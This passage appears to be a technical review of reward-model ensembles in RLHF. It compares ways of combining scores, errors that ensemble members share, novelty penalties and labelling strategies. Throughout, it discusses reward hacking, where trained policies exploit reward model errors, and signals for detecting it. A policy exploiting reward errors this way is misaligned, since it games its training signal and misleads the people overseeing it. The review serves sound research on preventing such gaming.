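Between A and B, the mean picks B because of a single score of 6, while the other two rules pick A. With a penalty strength λ below about 0.08, the penalised rule would also pick B. Suppose that C is really the worst of the three, but all the models overrate it because they score a confident tone as if it were accuracy. All three rules would still rank C first, because the scores contain no sign of the error.

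The minimum and the variance penalty also require the models' scores to share a zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary training does not provide one, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Suppose one model gives responses X and Y scores of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2. The minimum picks X, by 1 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores would make the minimum pick Y, by 2 to 1. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the mean would also switch the choice to Y, while the mean alone would still pick X. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero.

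Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

combined score = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β) over the members' scores r)

Here β controls how cautious the result is. The result approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. For response B, it is 1.97 when β is 5 and 1.12 when β is 1. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) approximates this formula. It is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution but can be very inaccurate when they do not. With a β of 1, it gives response B a score of −0.58, although no member scored B below 0.5.

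Their paper contains no experiments, but it explains why small ensembles estimate uncertainty poorly. With K members and normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and 100% for three. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. One alternative is a distributional reward model, a single model that outputs a probability distribution over scores. Hahami and colleagues stress that this model's uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are larger where its errors are larger.

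### Whether disagreement tracks error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble of reward models disagrees most where its predictions are least accurate. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model, using comparisons between summaries. They replaced the human raters with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability of each choice and could measure exactly how far the ensemble's prediction was from it. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in how the errors ranked.

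The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so a model's confidence can match its overall accuracy without showing which predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they came from the same pretrained model.

Coste and colleagues got much better results from ensembles that also shared a pretrained model. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its choices. To imitate disagreement between people, they reversed a quarter of the labels. When ensembles of 44-million-parameter models chose among up to 12,500 responses, taking the minimum score or penalising variance produced no overoptimisation, but taking the mean did. Final quality, as scored by the large model, was up to about 75% higher than with a single small model. That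 percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary.

Coste and colleagues found that, when they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, neither cautious rule prevented overoptimisation without a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean, but only by about 20% when training used the variance penalty. Maximising the mean evidently drives a policy towards responses on which the members disagree.

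Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 largest, with 3 billion parameters each, averaged 71.4% accuracy on familiar pairs of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 summaries more than half the time.

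When one of these reward models scored a response highest, models from the same pretraining run scored that response clearly higher than models from other runs did. Larger models showed the same gap. Shared pretraining therefore leads models to overestimate the same responses. Ensembles of five separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model.

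Some errors remained even with the more varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chatbots overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other rules for combining scores, although it worked well for Coste and colleagues.

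The two studies' results probably differ partly because they define quality differently. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the same large model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so any bias it had toward long answers would count as quality. Human comparisons can contain systematic flaws that every member of the ensemble learns, and a person reading the policy's responses will recognise these as errors.

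Pretraining each reward model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute, so developers look for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested one reward model with three output heads on a shared body. Policies trained with it scored about as well as policies trained with three separate reward models. But the scores came from a larger model in the same OPT family as the reward models, so they may not reflect errors common to the whole family.

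### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much disagreement can reveal. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and share a zero point for each prompt. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

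For five models with σ² = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

As the errors of the reward models in an ensemble become more correlated, their mean score becomes less reliable and the models agree more. Adding models helps little when the correlation is high. With a correlation of 0.8, the mean of even a hundred models is only about as reliable as that of 1.25 independent ones.

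Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Response C's scores of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9 would be the same whether its quality was 4 and the shared error 0, or its quality was 1 and the shared error 3. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or a further assumption about the errors.

Errors that reward models share do more harm when the best-scoring response is chosen from a larger set. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and no constant offset for the prompt, the average overestimate of the best-scoring response out of K is at most √(2v × ln K), where v is the variance of the error in the models' mean score. For 1,000 responses and five models whose errors each have variance 1, this limit is 1.7 if the errors are independent and 3.4 if they have a correlation of 0.8.

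The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward when an ensemble disagrees about an action's value or when annotators disagree about its reward. It assumes that errors are never large where this uncertainty is small, but shared errors violate that assumption. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds with simulated annotators. This is evidence that it works when disagreement accompanies the errors, but the method would not reduce the score of a response like C.

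Training each member on different comparisons is another way to make members differ. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train one policy on each. Apart from a correction for each prompt, the combined policy gives each response the lowest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the total to one. Suppose two members assign these probabilities to the only three possible responses:

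| Response | First member | Second member | Lower value | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Y | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Z | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The combined policy favours Y, which neither member ranked first but both rated as reasonable. In tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, this method consistently outperformed ordinary training with the same kind of comparisons.

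Splitting the data among ensemble members gives each one fewer examples to learn from. Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because reward models trained on less performed worse. Gleave and Irving resampled the data for each member and found that disagreement did not track error significantly better. Splitting also cannot remove a habit that most raters share, because the habit will appear in every part.

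### Distance from familiar responses

A single reward model can provide a measure of novelty without an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the policy. Its predictions should be accurate on similar responses and poor on unusual ones, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward:

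adjusted score = reward − λ × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

They tested this with the language model Llama-3.2-3B and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The small network learned only from answers to school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. The other two test sets contain harder mathematics and a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose among 512 responses, with the method's best result for any number of responses in brackets:

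| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward and novelty penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Novelty penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. The reward model's features seem to have been important, because accuracy with 512 responses never exceeded 74.9% in a control where the small network learned to predict a random network's output instead. On the other two test sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so much of the benefit there may have come from avoiding a reward model that was a poor guide to those questions. Choosing the most typical response is reasonable when the policy's usual answer is correct, but would work poorly when the best answer is unusual.

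Distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement can also conflict as warning signs. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on comparisons at three levels of conservatism (how strongly training holds a policy to its starting behaviour). They then trained each version further on GSM8K against an ensemble of three smaller Qwen3 reward models. More conservative versions wrote responses closer to the reward models' training data, but average disagreement rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. The study also reports more reward hacking in the more conservative versions.

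This is weak evidence that conservatism causes reward hacking. Three settings fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the ordering alone cannot support the reported significance below 0.05. The study measures hacking as the rise in reward minus the rise in accuracy, but this difference was negative for most of training. The paper interprets a negative difference as the reward model overestimating quality, although its definition implies the reverse. Its explanation also requires conservative policies to produce much less varied text, but the measured randomness was almost identical across the three settings.

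The contrast between distance and disagreement is still plausible, because Sahoo and colleagues measured how far a response's features were from the training data's average. The average of the cow and camel pictures has neither a shape nor a ground, so a picture close to it would not resemble any training example.

### What each signal detects

A third signal is a falling score from a stronger evaluator while the reward model's own score keeps rising. The three signals respond to different problems:

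| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Scores that depend on accidents of training, such as B's | Errors that all members share, such as C's |
| Distance from familiar responses | Unusual features, even if every member gives the same score | Wrong scores for ordinary-looking responses |
| A stronger evaluator's falling score | Shared errors of the ensemble that the evaluator does not make | Errors that the evaluator also makes |

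Only the last signal provides outside evidence about response C, but noise in the evaluator can distort it. Afrin and Shihab show that if the evaluator's errors have variance τ² and are independent of the ensemble's, an audit overestimates the variance of the mean's error by τ² and leaves disagreement unchanged. With five independent models and a τ² of 0.5, the audit estimate would be 0.70 instead of 0.20, and the evaluator's errors would look like errors shared by the models. Using two evaluators with independent errors solves this, because the covariance between the two audits excludes each evaluator's noise. An exact check of the final answer and a separate judge model would be a better pair than two similar language models.

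A stronger evaluator usually costs more to run, so a developer may prefer to use it on a sample of responses. As in an audit of rival classifiers, that sample should include some responses on which the ensemble agrees, especially high-scoring ones like C.

### When to penalise and when to collect labels

Every penalty for uncertainty can also lower the scores of responses that are better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava. Suppose every reward model in an ensemble gives a familiar response a score of 4, while a response in a new style gets 7, 5 and 3. If both averages are correct, the new response is better by 1 point. Ranking by the lowest score still puts it behind, at 3 to 4, and so does subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the average, at 3.67 to 4. Subtracting only 0.1 times the variance puts it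 ahead, at 4.73 to 4.

The loss can become permanent in training, because a policy that receives low rewards for the new style will stop producing it, and the developer will never collect the examples that could show its value. Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep all selected responses close to the policy's usual ones, because these methods block improvements as well as errors. Their own penalty is more selective, but it also lowers the scores of good responses with unfamiliar features.

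Penalising unsupported scores makes sense when a mistake would be serious, the kind of unfamiliar response is rare, or nobody can judge the response in time. If the same kind of response recurs, collecting labels is usually better, because one set of labels applies to every later response of that kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

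Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the new style is better, by an amount worth 10p per response, and a 70% chance that it is worse. A cautious policy never uses the style. Labels would let the developer adopt it only if it is better, for an average gain of 3p per response. If raters prefer the new style 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. At £2 each, the comparisons cost £400, which the average gain would cover after about 13,000 responses, or somewhat more because the test could miss a real improvement. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a specialised tool might never reach it.

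Gleave and Irving found that using disagreement between ensemble members to choose which comparisons to label was not significantly better than choosing at random. Selecting by low confidence or by a third method did not significantly help either. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. They suggest that selecting by low confidence often picks out pairs on which people are divided, so each label is partly random. An earlier study by Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement helped in about three quarters of its simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

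The program could only choose from existing pairs of summaries, and Gleave and Irving note that newly written pairs might be more informative. A developer can create such pairs by taking the current policy's highest-scoring responses and pairing each with an ordinary response to the same prompt. The new labels then cover the responses where optimisation is most likely to have exploited the reward model's errors. Coste and colleagues did not retrain their reward models during optimisation, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when developers regularly add new labels.

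Labels from hurried raters can reinforce an error. Gleave and Irving cite a project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a policy that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers blamed time pressure, because raters could quickly see that a copied sentence was accurate. More comparisons made in the same way would have supported the same scores. Correcting the scores would have required giving raters enough time to read each article in full, even if that meant fewer labels.
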